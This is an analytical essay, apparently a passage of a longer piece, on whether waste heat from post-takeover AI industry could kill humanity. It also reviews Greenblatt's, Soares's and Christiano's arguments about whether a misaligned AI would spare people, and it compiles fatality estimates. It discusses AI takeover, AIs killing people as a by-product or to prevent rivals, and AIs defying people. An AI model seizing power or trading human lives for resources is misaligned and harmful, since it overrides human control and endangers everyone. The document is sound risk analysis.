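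The range in the bottom row depends on how much of the heat goes into evaporating water instead of warming it. A deeper mixed layer would also warm less. If it were 100 metres deep, a year of heating at the power of absorbed sunlight would warm it by about 21 kelvin instead of 35.

Land and air heat up faster than the sea. Warming the air above a square metre of ground takes only about as much heat as warming a layer of water 2.5 metres deep over the same area. If all the machines stood on land and released as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, they would add about 800 watts per square metre of land. That is nearly as much as the tropical sun delivers at noon, and it would continue day and night. Inland air could warm by tens of degrees within a week, while the sea warmed by only one. Winds would carry much of this heat out to sea, so coasts and small islands would be safer. The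 ocean temperatures in the first column therefore understate how hot the middle of a continent could get.

The deep ocean warms far more slowly than the surface. *The physics of climate change* (2018) estimates that the mixed layer adjusts to a change in heating in about 6 years and the deep ocean in about 600. In the meantime, the surface stays somewhat cooler than it eventually will be, because it is still passing heat downwards. *A fractal climate response function* represents the ocean as an electrical circuit in which a resistor connects a small store of heat at the top to a much larger one below. In its example, the fast response covers almost two thirds of the final warming before the slow response takes over. These models describe global warming of a few degrees, and industry on this scale would push the climate far outside that range. But both suggest that the surface could become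 deadly while most of the sea was still cold.

The 6 years are longer than the table might suggest because they include feedbacks. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* explains that feedbacks respond to changes in temperature, not to the heating itself. They would hardly affect the first few weeks, but they would raise the final temperature and lengthen the time to reach it.

The ocean would offer much better protection if the heat spread through all of it. The whole ocean can hold about 75 times as much heat as its top 50 metres, so a year of heating at the rate Earth absorbs sunlight would warm it by less than 1 kelvin. One LessWrong commenter has suggested that an AI might put its machines in the sea because cold water is a good coolant. But warm water rises, so most of the machines' heat would collect near the surface unless they kept stirring the ocean from top to bottom.

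### The heat released while industry grows

Industry would not switch on at full power. It would release heat all the way up, and how much depends on its doubling time. If energy use has grown exponentially for a while, the warming of the mixed layer at any moment is roughly

ΔT = P / (λ + C ln 2 / D)

P is the extra heat in watts per square metre at that moment, and D is the doubling time in seconds. C is the heat needed to warm the mixed layer by 1 kelvin, 1.45 × 10⁸ joules per square metre of the Earth's surface. λ is the extra heat that the planet radiates for each kelvin of warming, about 3.3 watts per square metre.

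| Doubling time | Warming if all plants stop at 1,000 times 2025 energy use | Warming if they stop at 6,300 times | Time from the thousandfold level to 42 K of warming if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 0.2 K | 1.4 K | under 8 weeks |
| A month | 0.9 K | 6 K | under 6 months |
| A year | 6 K | 36 K | about 3 years |

The objection is strongest when industry grows very fast. An AI that doubled its industry every week and turned everything off at a thousand times today's energy use would hardly warm the sea. But if it kept building on Earth at that rate for another eight weeks, it would make the planet uninhabitable, because fast growth shortens the safe period as well as the build-up.

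Slower growth gives the ocean more time to warm. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Even if industry doubled every year, as Forethought expect of the first self-copying robots, the build-up alone would warm the sea by 6 kelvin by the time energy use had risen a thousandfold, and by about 36 kelvin by the time it matched sunlight. The objection holds only if growth has sped up a great deal by then, as Forethought expect, so that industry passes through these levels quickly enough.

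### After the plants stop

The planet would take time to cool after the plants were switched off, because the limit on how much heat a moist atmosphere can send to space also slows cooling. Kane and Miles cite published values for this limit between 280 and 310 watts per square metre for a planet of the Earth's mass. Sunlight already supplies about 240 of those watts, which leaves 40 to 70 to shed the excess heat.

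At that rate, the top 50 metres of the ocean would cool by about 9 to 15 kelvin a year. After a year of waste heat equal to the sunlight Earth absorbs, the sea would need another 1.5 to 2.5 years to cool to within 12 kelvin of its present temperature. It might recover faster, because the deep ocean would take up some of the heat and because, as Leconte and colleagues found, dry regions let out more infrared than saturated air does. Even so, people would have to survive the cooling period as well as the heating.

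The Earth might also fail to recover. If it lost so much ice and cloud that it reflected only about 17% of sunlight instead of 29%, it would absorb more than the lower estimates of the limit and keep warming even with every machine switched off. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) mentions a 1997 study by Rennó, which modeled a simple atmosphere up to 330 kelvin and found more than one possible stable climate. On a planet like that, a short burst of heat could push the climate into a hotter state that would persist after the heating stopped. It is uncertain whether the real Earth could reach such a state under today's sunlight.

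### Could people wait it out?

Some people might survive without any help from an AI, depending on what they could keep running. (*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also considers an AI that boils the oceans but keeps people in a shelter, which is a question about the AI's motives.)

People would shelter first in air-conditioned buildings, which would probably also be the first refuges to fail. Many ordinary air conditioners are designed for outdoor air no hotter than about 45 to 50 °C, and all of them need electricity, which the AI would control after a takeover. One LessWrong commenter, writing about attacks by a superintelligence in general, argued that hospitals, power grids and supply chains keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths rise very suddenly. Cooling would follow the same pattern. A heatwave might kill few of a city's people while the power was on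 and most of them once it failed.

Going underground solves much of the heat problem. Rock conducts heat so slowly that a shelter 30 metres down would warm by almost nothing after a year of heating at the surface, and by about a quarter of the surface warming after ten years. The people inside would each produce about 100 watts of heat, which they would have to remove. They would also need clean air, water, light and spare parts. A person eats the equivalent of roughly 240 kilograms of dry grain a year, so a thousand people would need about 700 tonnes for three years. Storing that much is feasible, but people would have to do it before the harvests failed.

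Submarine crews could survive for a shorter time. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water and can stay in the still-cold water below the warm surface layer. But it typically carries only about three months of food, which is enough to outlast a few weeks of heating but not the years of cooling that might follow.

The heat would take longer to become lethal at high latitudes. The interior of Antarctica averages around −50 °C, so it could warm by 35 kelvin and still be well below freezing. Extra heat equal to absorbed sunlight, spread evenly, would melt about 24 metres of ice a year from the ice sheet, which averages about two kilometres thick. Hot, wet air from the oceans would speed up the melting. But only about a thousand people spend the winter there, and they depend on food from elsewhere.

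A year of heating at the power of absorbed sunlight could kill billions of people without killing everyone. It is harder to say whether the survivors could last, because they would need soil, seed and tolerable weather when their stores ran out. By the time they emerged, a Dyson swarm might also have blocked the sunlight, a danger that *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years, so the outcome would still count if the last survivors held out underground for decades before dying out.

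### What would turn the plants off?

An indifferent AI might shut its plants down because it wanted their metal elsewhere, found that machines in space made better use of the fuel, or decided that cooling the plants on a hot planet was no longer worth the trouble. Wear alone would not end the heating, because robots that can build a fusion plant can presumably repair one. If the AI stopped its plants to take the Earth apart for materials, the heating might end early, but the dismantling would kill everyone anyway.

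The estimates of time saved compare schedules for expansion. They don't forecast peak power on Earth or when the machinery there stops, so we can't use them to judge how likely any of this is. The short-window objection succeeds if industry stays near a thousand times today's energy use and shuts down within weeks. If industry releases ten times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, even a week could kill most people on land, and a year would leave no refuge at the surface. If it releases only as much as the Earth absorbs but keeps running, the oceans would delay the deaths by a few years at most.

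## Would an AI slow down to keep the Earth habitable?

An AI that controlled every power plant on Earth could keep the heat below a deadly level if it wanted to. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) that there is a good chance it would at least want to keep people alive.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if AIs with no motive at all to spare people held effectively all power, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks a very weak motive could be enough to prevent this. Keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects most of the AIs' loss to come from this delay, and estimates it at well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

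### What a month is worth

The billionth is easy to check. Because the universe is expanding, even a signal sent today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by roughly one light year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so

share lost ≈ 3t / R

where t is the delay in years and R is 16.5 billion. The last column assumes, as a round number, that ten billion galaxies are within reach.

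| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| A month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.15 |
| A year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 |
| Three years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 |

Even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the galaxies it could reach, so Greenblatt's conclusion doesn't require the one-month estimate to be exact. However, it assumes a patient AI, because the formula values a galaxy equally whether the AI reaches it early or late.

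Paul Christiano had made a similar estimate in 2023. Replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". He added that the delay would shrink to days or hours if AI progress were as fast as Soares and his colleagues expect, which he finds implausible. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt gives a construction schedule to support the estimate of a month.

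### How people could outlive the oceans

Greenblatt ranks three things an AI might preserve by how many resources preserving each would take, from most to least. Uploads are scans of people's brains detailed enough for a computer to run.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | The oceans |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | under three years' delay, probably under one | survive |
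| People in shelters | probably under a month's delay | may boil |
| Uploads only | perhaps a trillionth of all resources | may boil |

On this view, the oceans could boil without humans going extinct. An AI that cared slightly about people and not at all about whales or forests might shelter people instead of keeping the Earth habitable. Greenblatt told a commenter how this could work. The AI would expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people into them, and then finish expanding.

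The building work looks manageable, because an industry a thousand times the size of today's could produce ten years of current world output in under four days. If each of eight billion people needed 10 kilowatts for cooling, food and air, they would use 80 terawatts, or about 0.4% of that industry's energy.

Moving everyone in time would be harder. If industry doubled every week, the AI would have less than eight weeks between the thousandfold level and an uninhabitable planet. Unless it paused growth, it would have to shelter more than 140 million people a day. If industry doubled every year, the AI would have more time, but the sea would already be about 6 kelvin warmer at the thousandfold level, so it would have to start moving people while its industry was smaller.

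Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would take at most a thousand times the resources of storing them as uploads. One commenter doubted this, since a stored scan needs no food. Greenblatt answered that both options require a delay while the AI gathers everyone up before the heat kills them, and that this delay would lose far more resources than feeding people afterwards would use. By the table above, a month's delay loses the equivalent of 15 billion stars, so giving the survivors a whole star would hardly change the total.

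Soares argued that survivors might build a rival superintelligence, so the AI would also have to watch them. A commenter on his post replied that even several AI guards per person would use a negligible share of the AI's resources.

An uploaded person may not count as having survived. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless people consent to it or would be content with it on reflection, and he also counts a scan that is never run as death. Another commenter expected many religious people to find uploading more frightening than dying. Shelters avoid this problem, so they matter more in deciding whether heat would cause extinction.

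### Where a motive could come from

The simplest possible reason for an AI to slow down is that it cares a little about people because of how its developers trained it. The other is that someone else gives it a reason to keep people alive. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans.

Greenblatt also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, humans who kept control of their AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people. In related proposals, an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose. Soares told Christiano that one well-known version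 of this idea had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

Greenblatt said that maybe 60% of his optimism rests on trade rather than on the AI's own kindness. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to save people at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fail to save them at about 20%. Together these give about a 70% chance that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, strong enough that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to saving people. After several adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction if misaligned AIs take over.

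A reader of the post on Redwood's site accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at 10 to 15% at most. The reader gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10% to aliens. The reader argued that getting an AI to care about people for their own sake would take so much success in alignment that the developers would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and the difference between 85% and 15% matters far more to the outcome than whether the delay lasts a week or a year.

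### A billionth of everything is still a galaxy

Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars. In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter argued that an AI could prefer a world with people in it and still want the galaxy more. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples.

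An example from the reader on Redwood's site shows how serious this objection is. The reader imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use for its own ends as a gain of 1,000, and thought it would slow its expansion to save eight billion people. At those values, eight billion people are worth 8 million stars, while a month's delay would lose the AI about 15 billion, so it would wait only about 23 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each human life at about two stars.

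Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He agrees that a preference would not save anyone if it became negligible beside a large enough gain, but he thinks people show the kind of concern he means all the time. For example, even someone who cares a lot about maximising total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

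Another participant called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share this human habit of ignoring scale. Greenblatt answered only that an advanced AI might well have preferences that do not grow in step with the number of galaxies, and that such preferences could be very unlike ours. That modest claim is reasonable, since nobody knows how a superintelligence would weigh large numbers. But it makes the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources weaker than it seemed. The AI would give up a small share of its resources but an enormous number of stars, so the argument holds only if the AI cares about the share rather than the absolute amount.

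Christiano argues from what people already do. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they hardly care about, or on treating fictional characters well. Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that hardly anyone keeps forty-one stones in their house or feeds the nearest anthill, though either would cost almost nothing.

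Humanity spends $100 a year on almost any cause because, among billions of people, a few will be interested in it. A single AI may or may not have interests as varied. Christiano expects it would, because he thinks few minds have simple and fully consistent preferences.

### Would it keep people as they are?

Soares answered Greenblatt on Twitter. He thought any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy those preferences. He was also sceptical that AIs would sell copies of people to aliens, though he acknowledged the possibility.

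He and Yudkowsky explain the distortion at more length in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, because they want other things too. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would likewise want to make changes. The instruction to give free people what they want can also go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these only as illustrations. They mostly expect that an AI would never pick up such a preference, or would lose it as it modified itself.

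In most of these examples, people are still alive, at least for a while. The argument is strong evidence that an AI that cared slightly about people would not produce a good future, but much weaker evidence that it would let everyone die of heat. Soares and Greenblatt also use the word "death" differently. If an AI replaced people with an improved version of humanity, Soares would count the original people as dead. Greenblatt would too if the changes were drastic and nobody had agreed to them, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely.

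Greenblatt's best reply is to ask whether humans, if they were in charge and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, would do something the aliens found as bad as being killed. He thinks people would probably respect the aliens' wishes, and that AIs could develop a similar respect without any special effort from their developers. One commenter disagreed, imagining aliens whose deepest moral conviction was that a machine should turn them all, including their children, into paperclips, and predicted that many people would demand violent intervention. This is a good example of respect giving way to other values, though the intervention would be meant to keep the aliens alive.

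A commenter on Soares's post described an AI that has no wish for humans to exist but still avoids trampling on whoever is already there, as a considerate builder might leave an inhabited nest alone. This kind of respect would be less easily distorted, because the AI would have no ideal human to compare us with. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment.

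In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares call cases of survival "niche scenarios" that should not distract from the main danger. They compare the book's title to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that they will die, even though a doctor might manage to save them. This is a fair defence of a warning, but it doesn't help estimate how likely survival is. Greenblatt says his disagreement about the likelihood of survival should not change what people do about AI.

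### Impatience and neglect

Greenblatt says a small motive would fail to save people if the AI were impatient, made a mistake, or were racing against others.

By impatience he means that the AI loses much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. A great many possible AIs are impatient in this sense. A millionth a month is about 0.001% a year. An AI that discounted the future by 3% a year, as an economist might when assessing a new railway, would lose a quarter of a percent of its value by waiting a month. To accept that loss for people's sake, it would have to care about them billions of times more than an AI that would give up only a trillionth.

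Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to make a deal with humans instead. This is true of very impatient AIs, but one with a 3% annual discount rate that needed five years to take over would still value power at about 86% of what it would be worth immediately, so it would have plenty of reason to try.

An AI might also intend to save people but never do it. Greenblatt says human organisations almost never handle tiny, cheap priorities well when they are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such a failure plausible but unlikely. The commenter who mentioned peaches was more worried, because saving people takes many steps and the AI could change its mind at each one. With a 90% chance of continuing at each step, it would complete a fifty-step plan only about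 one time in 200. An AI that could commit itself to a plan would not have this problem.

### Why a race changes the price

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A whole civilisation loses almost nothing by pausing for a few days, but if one of several rivals pauses, the others can take what it would have had.

Suppose two AIs have equal industries, and the final division of the universe depends on their relative size. If one pauses for a time d while the other keeps doubling every D, the one that paused ends up with

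share = 1 / (1 + 2^(d/D))

| Doubling time | Share after pausing for five days | Share after pausing for a month |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 38% | 5% |
| A month | 47% | 33% |
| A year | 49.8% | 49% |

If both pause for a month, each keeps half, and they lose only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. Two AIs that each cared slightly about people would therefore prefer a joint pause to a race. Without an agreement, each would keep building, because an AI that paused alone could lose most of its share.

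If only one of two rival AIs shut down its power plants to keep the Earth cool, that would not save anyone, because the other AI's plants would keep heating the planet.

One AI could build shelters without its rival's help. If they took as much work as everything the world now produces in a year, an industry a thousand times larger could build them in about nine hours, and supplying them with energy would delay the AI by roughly another hour. If its industry doubled every week, those ten hours would reduce its final share from 50% to 49%. That is a small loss for an AI that cares a good deal about people, but it is still about 2% of what the AI would otherwise get, millions of times more than the billionth in Greenblatt's argument. Even the motive he calls "large", a thousandth, might not be enough to make an AI build the shelters.

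It is therefore crucial whether advanced AIs would have learned to coordinate, which the LessWrong participant gave as a reason to expect the oceans to survive. The claim has some merit, since AIs able to check each other's code or power plants might make promises that human governments cannot, and they would gain a great deal by avoiding a war. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argued that several AIs could agree to divide the universe. Another replied that coordination is difficult for reasons that intelligence does not remove, and that it is not clear why AIs would cooperate more easily with one another than with people.

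Even if the AIs coordinated successfully, that might not help us. The commenter who expected them to divide the universe also thought they could "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else. Each AI would give up almost nothing under a treaty to slow down on Earth, but at least one would need enough reason to propose it, and all of them would have to agree before the heat became deadly.

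Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner would have no rivals left, and by waiting a month it would again lose less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. Heat from a race would kill people only if the race continued until industry was nearly a thousand times its present size. But a race could begin well before any takeover, since Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technology that a rapid industrial expansion would bring.

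## Would people die of something else first?

Even if no AI slowed down for our sake, people might die before the oceans boiled, either from much milder heat or from something unrelated to heat. Talk of boiling oceans might therefore mislead readers about how people would die.

### How much heat a body can stand

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to pass it to the surrounding air. In hot weather the body does this mainly by sweating, which works less well in humid air because sweat evaporates more slowly. The wet-bulb temperature, which depends on both heat and humidity, is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. It is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool something to. Air at 45 °C has a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C at 50% relative humidity, but only about 26 °C at 20%.

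Skin is normally about 35 °C. Once the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, sweat can no longer carry heat away, and even a healthy person sitting in the shade with a fan and plenty of water keeps getting hotter. If none of the 100 watts of heat a resting body produces escaped, a 70-kilogram person would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour and reach 42 °C, which is usually fatal, in about three and a half hours. The usual estimate of survival time is six hours, because some heat escapes as the skin warms.

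That limit is theoretical, and people start to overheat at lower wet-bulb temperatures. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested young, healthy adults doing light activity. The volunteers' core temperature began to climb without levelling off at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C in humid air, and 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air, where they could not sweat fast enough. People can survive above these thresholds for a time, but they will die if they stay there long enough.

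In today's climate, the yearly peak in wet-bulb temperature is typically 26 or 27 °C, and it seldom passes 31 °C anywhere. In climate models, the peak rises by roughly three quarters of a degree for each degree of global warming. Average warming of 11 or 12 degrees would therefore push the hottest hours of the year past 35 °C across most of the land where people now live, which agrees with Balbi and Lingam's range of 10 to 12 kelvin. If the limit is 31 °C, as in the experiments, about 6 degrees would be enough. People with a cool room could still get through those hours, and the coldest regions would stay survivable for much longer. Halving the deadly amount of warming would bring forward the date when heat becomes deadly by only about the time industry takes to double.

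These estimates assume that the air gets moister as the planet warms. Machines on land would heat the air directly, faster than the sea could supply the moisture. Suppose they warmed air at 30 °C and 60% humidity by 15 degrees without adding any water. The relative humidity would fall to about 27%, and the wet-bulb temperature would rise by less than 5 degrees, to about 29 °C. That is well within the theoretical limit but more than the volunteers could cope with in hot, dry air. The lower limits therefore matter more for waste heat than for ordinary global warming. (Power plants that evaporated water for cooling would make the air moister, and so more dangerous.)

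### Hunger or heatstroke

Heat would also damage crops. Rice and maize set little grain if temperatures rise much above 35 °C during flowering. Each degree of global warming cuts average maize yields by about 7% and wheat yields by about 6%, although those estimates cover only the first few degrees and the losses probably get steeper after that. The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of grain. At 240 kilograms per person per year, that would feed eight billion people for less than six months, even if none went to animals.

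Whether people starved or overheated first would depend on how fast industry grew. If it doubled every year, about three years would pass between the thousandfold level and an uninhabitable planet, and several harvests would fail in that time. If it doubled every week, the same change would take less than eight weeks, and people would die of heat before stored food ran out.

People would die long before the oceans boiled, but this makes the extinction scenario easier to defend, because killing people with waste heat takes far less power than boiling the oceans.

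### Solar panels instead of wheat

An AI seeking more electricity might starve people before its waste heat killed them. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a fear that AIs will gain control, decide they need more energy and cover all our farmland with solar panels, so that everyone starves. He attributes this fear to the most worried people and does not forecast it himself. He thinks extinction is less likely than dangers such as automated fraud, mass surveillance and mass unemployment, and would come after them.

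The arithmetic supports this order of events. Sunlight at the ground averages around 200 watts per square metre, so solar panels that turned a fifth of it into electricity would yield 40 watts per square metre. Panels covering all the world's cropland, about 16 million square kilometres, would supply about 640 terawatts, or 34 times today's energy use. Industry would reach that level of energy use after five doublings, while lethal heat would take nine or ten.

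Solar panels on every square metre of land, including Antarctica, would supply only about 310 times today's energy use. If they reflected 10% of the light and the ground beneath had reflected 30%, they would eventually warm the Earth by three or four degrees. By then the panels would have covered all farmland, but the heat itself would not yet endanger most people.

An indifferent AI would have no reason to start with farmland, though. Deserts are sunnier and emptier, and they cover at least as much land as crops do. Using them first would delay the loss of farmland by a doubling or two.

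A fusion plant takes up very little land for the power it supplies, so an AI with fusion could leave most farms alone until the heat ruined them. The threat to farmland is therefore a good objection to the prediction that a solar-powered AI would kill people with heat, but not to the same prediction about the fusion-powered AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### An ending that nobody intends

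Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a longer story about the loss of farmland in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. "Omnicide" is their word for killing all or almost all humans. They sort such events into five cases, according to whether a state, an institution, a few individuals, an AI or no one intended the killing. They write one story for each case and present the stories as possibilities that people can avoid, without giving probabilities.

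In the story without intent, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people grow fond of them. Some countries give robots legal rights and let AIs hold office. Robots then take over nearly all paid work and become the economy's main customers. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. Robots kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

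The dates look too early. Critch and Tsimerman imagine robots making up about 2% of the humanoids in big cities. A city of ten million people would then have about 200,000 robots, more than twice as many humanoid robots as manufacturers had made in total by the time of Forethought's 2025 note. The mechanism could still work later, however, because it requires only that machines can outbid people for land and that nobody protects the people who are outbid.

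A waste-heat extinction would also count as unintentional in this scheme, since the AI would be trying to run its factories, not to kill anyone. If the same AI used people as raw material, the killing would count as intentional, even though the AI's attitude to people could be much the same. In the story of intentional killing, a group of AIs waits until robots can run the whole economy, then harvests the biosphere, including the surviving humans, for fuel and building materials.

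### Several causes at once

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that human extinction is "overdetermined" because an indifferent AI would have more than one sufficient reason to do things that kill everybody. It could burn the biosphere for energy, enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere and leave the Earth to freeze, or kill people so that they could never build a rival. He does not list waste heat. In his reply, Paul Christiano raises damage to the climate, which he considers more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere.

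Soares said from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Freitas's figure of 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere gives about the same ratio. That much energy would meet the world's present demand for about 170 years, but an industry using a thousand times as much energy as the world does now would exhaust it in two months. The deuterium in the sea holds about 150 million times as much energy as the biosphere.

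Living things would therefore be valuable fuel for an AI just starting to expand but trivial for one with fusion. Soares answers that an AI would still burn them if they gave more energy than it took to collect them. Christiano called the gain a rounding error compared with the month or so of delay he thought sparing the Earth would require. Burning the biosphere would use only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the air, so people would starve rather than suffocate.

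An AI would have the most reason to fear a rival early on. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them while they tried to evade it. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict, but he argues that a very powerful one could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion. An AI that killed people to prevent a rival would probably do it while its industry was still small, many doublings before the heat became dangerous. If it had not killed them by the time the oceans were warming, it would probably be too powerful to need to.

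A LessWrong commenter made a more general argument in reply to a suggestion that the Earth freezing under a Dyson sphere might be a better way to explain the danger of AI. The commenter argued that if nobody in power cared about the Earth's inhabitants, smaller projects would have killed them as a side effect long before the sphere was well under way, and that if someone had cared enough to keep them alive until then, that care would continue. This is a good reason to doubt that people would live to see the oceans boil dry, which takes hundreds of times as much power as lethal warming if the AI does it within ten years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that heat would kill them, because an industry that causes lethal warming is itself one of the smaller projects.

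Christiano also thought three other causes of human deaths were more likely than pure indifference. Powerful AIs might fight one another, a weak AI might kill many people while taking over, or an AI might have a specific goal that left no room for us, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%. Heat could still kill people in some of these cases, since AIs at war would build as fast as they could and a planet-sized data centre would run very hot.

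### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is the fullest attempt to put numbers on these causes. Assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over, he gives about a 25% chance that everyone dies. On average, he expects about half of all people alive today to die.

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance | 15% chance |
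| The takeover itself | 25% of people, on average | 5% chance |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance | 4% chance |

The death estimates for the takeover itself apply if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. A weaker AI would have to kill more people to be confident of winning, and failed attempts could also kill many. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies would have a reason to kill fewer.

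Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He starts from the 70% chance, described in the previous section, that the AI has a small motive to keep people alive and that this is enough. Because the AI might care much more than slightly, he lowers the chance that the motive fails from 20% to 15%, which raises the 70% to about 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that nothing protects people. He lowers this to 25% because some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth.

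He gives no argument for the last step, from 25% to 15%. That step implies that if industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, it has a 60% chance of killing everyone. The 60% figure depends heavily on how long the heating lasts and whether people in shelters or cold regions could outlive it.

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, close to Greenblatt's total of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings average deaths to about half of all people.

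Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and says he ran out of time to discuss why an AI might have a motive to keep people alive, although the estimate depends mostly on that. Such estimates change easily. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant first estimated a one in three chance that a takeover kills literally everyone, but later lowered the chance that it kills even 99% of people to about 20%.

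### Would people fight back?

A LessWrong critic of Greenblatt's estimate objects that people would not wait passively for industry to kill them. Faced with boiling oceans, they would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic therefore expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone:

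| Outcome | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, the critic expects about 89% of people to die. The two sets of figures are consistent if the chance of a takeover is about 37% and outcomes in the middle row kill half of humanity on average. About one takeover in five would then fall in the middle row, so partial survival is less rare than the critic's argument suggests.

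The critic compares the outcome to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers and spares the rest. But unlike passengers in one cabin, people are spread over every continent and climate, so heat would not reach them all at once. Another participant in the debate, asked how a billion people could die without everyone dying, suggested huge wars, mass killing by an AI trying to hold on to power, and extreme environmental damage. A war today that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would kill about 300 million.

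The critic assumes that people would see the danger coming. They would see the construction well before they felt the heat. If industry doubled every month, then by the time its machines were using about thirty times as much energy as the whole world does now, nobody could miss them. Five months later, energy use would have risen a thousandfold, and the sea would still have warmed by less than a degree. Recognising the danger would be harder, because an AI that had not yet taken over would probably be building things for human owners, who would be getting rich from the growth.

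It is much less certain that people could still act. In Greenblatt's scenario, industrial expansion comes after the takeover is complete, when nobody is left who could stop it. If people could still win, the AI would not have taken over yet, and he would count any deaths in that fight as part of the takeover. The critic replies that people would die passively only if they lost all their power almost instantly. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, however, people give up jobs, votes and buying power over several years, often willingly, and have no means of winning by the time they resist. It is only a story, but it makes the critic's requirement of a sudden defeat look too strict.

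The critic also thinks it unlikely that an AI would care enough about people to take over without killing them, but too little to avoid killing billions afterwards. This argument assumes that a bloodless takeover would be harder for the AI, which is not obvious if it needs human allies. The critic has a stronger case for doubting that a rogue AI would weigh people's lives against galaxies at all. Current AIs that defy people have often adopted a confused or malicious persona. A superintelligence that broke down in the same way might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

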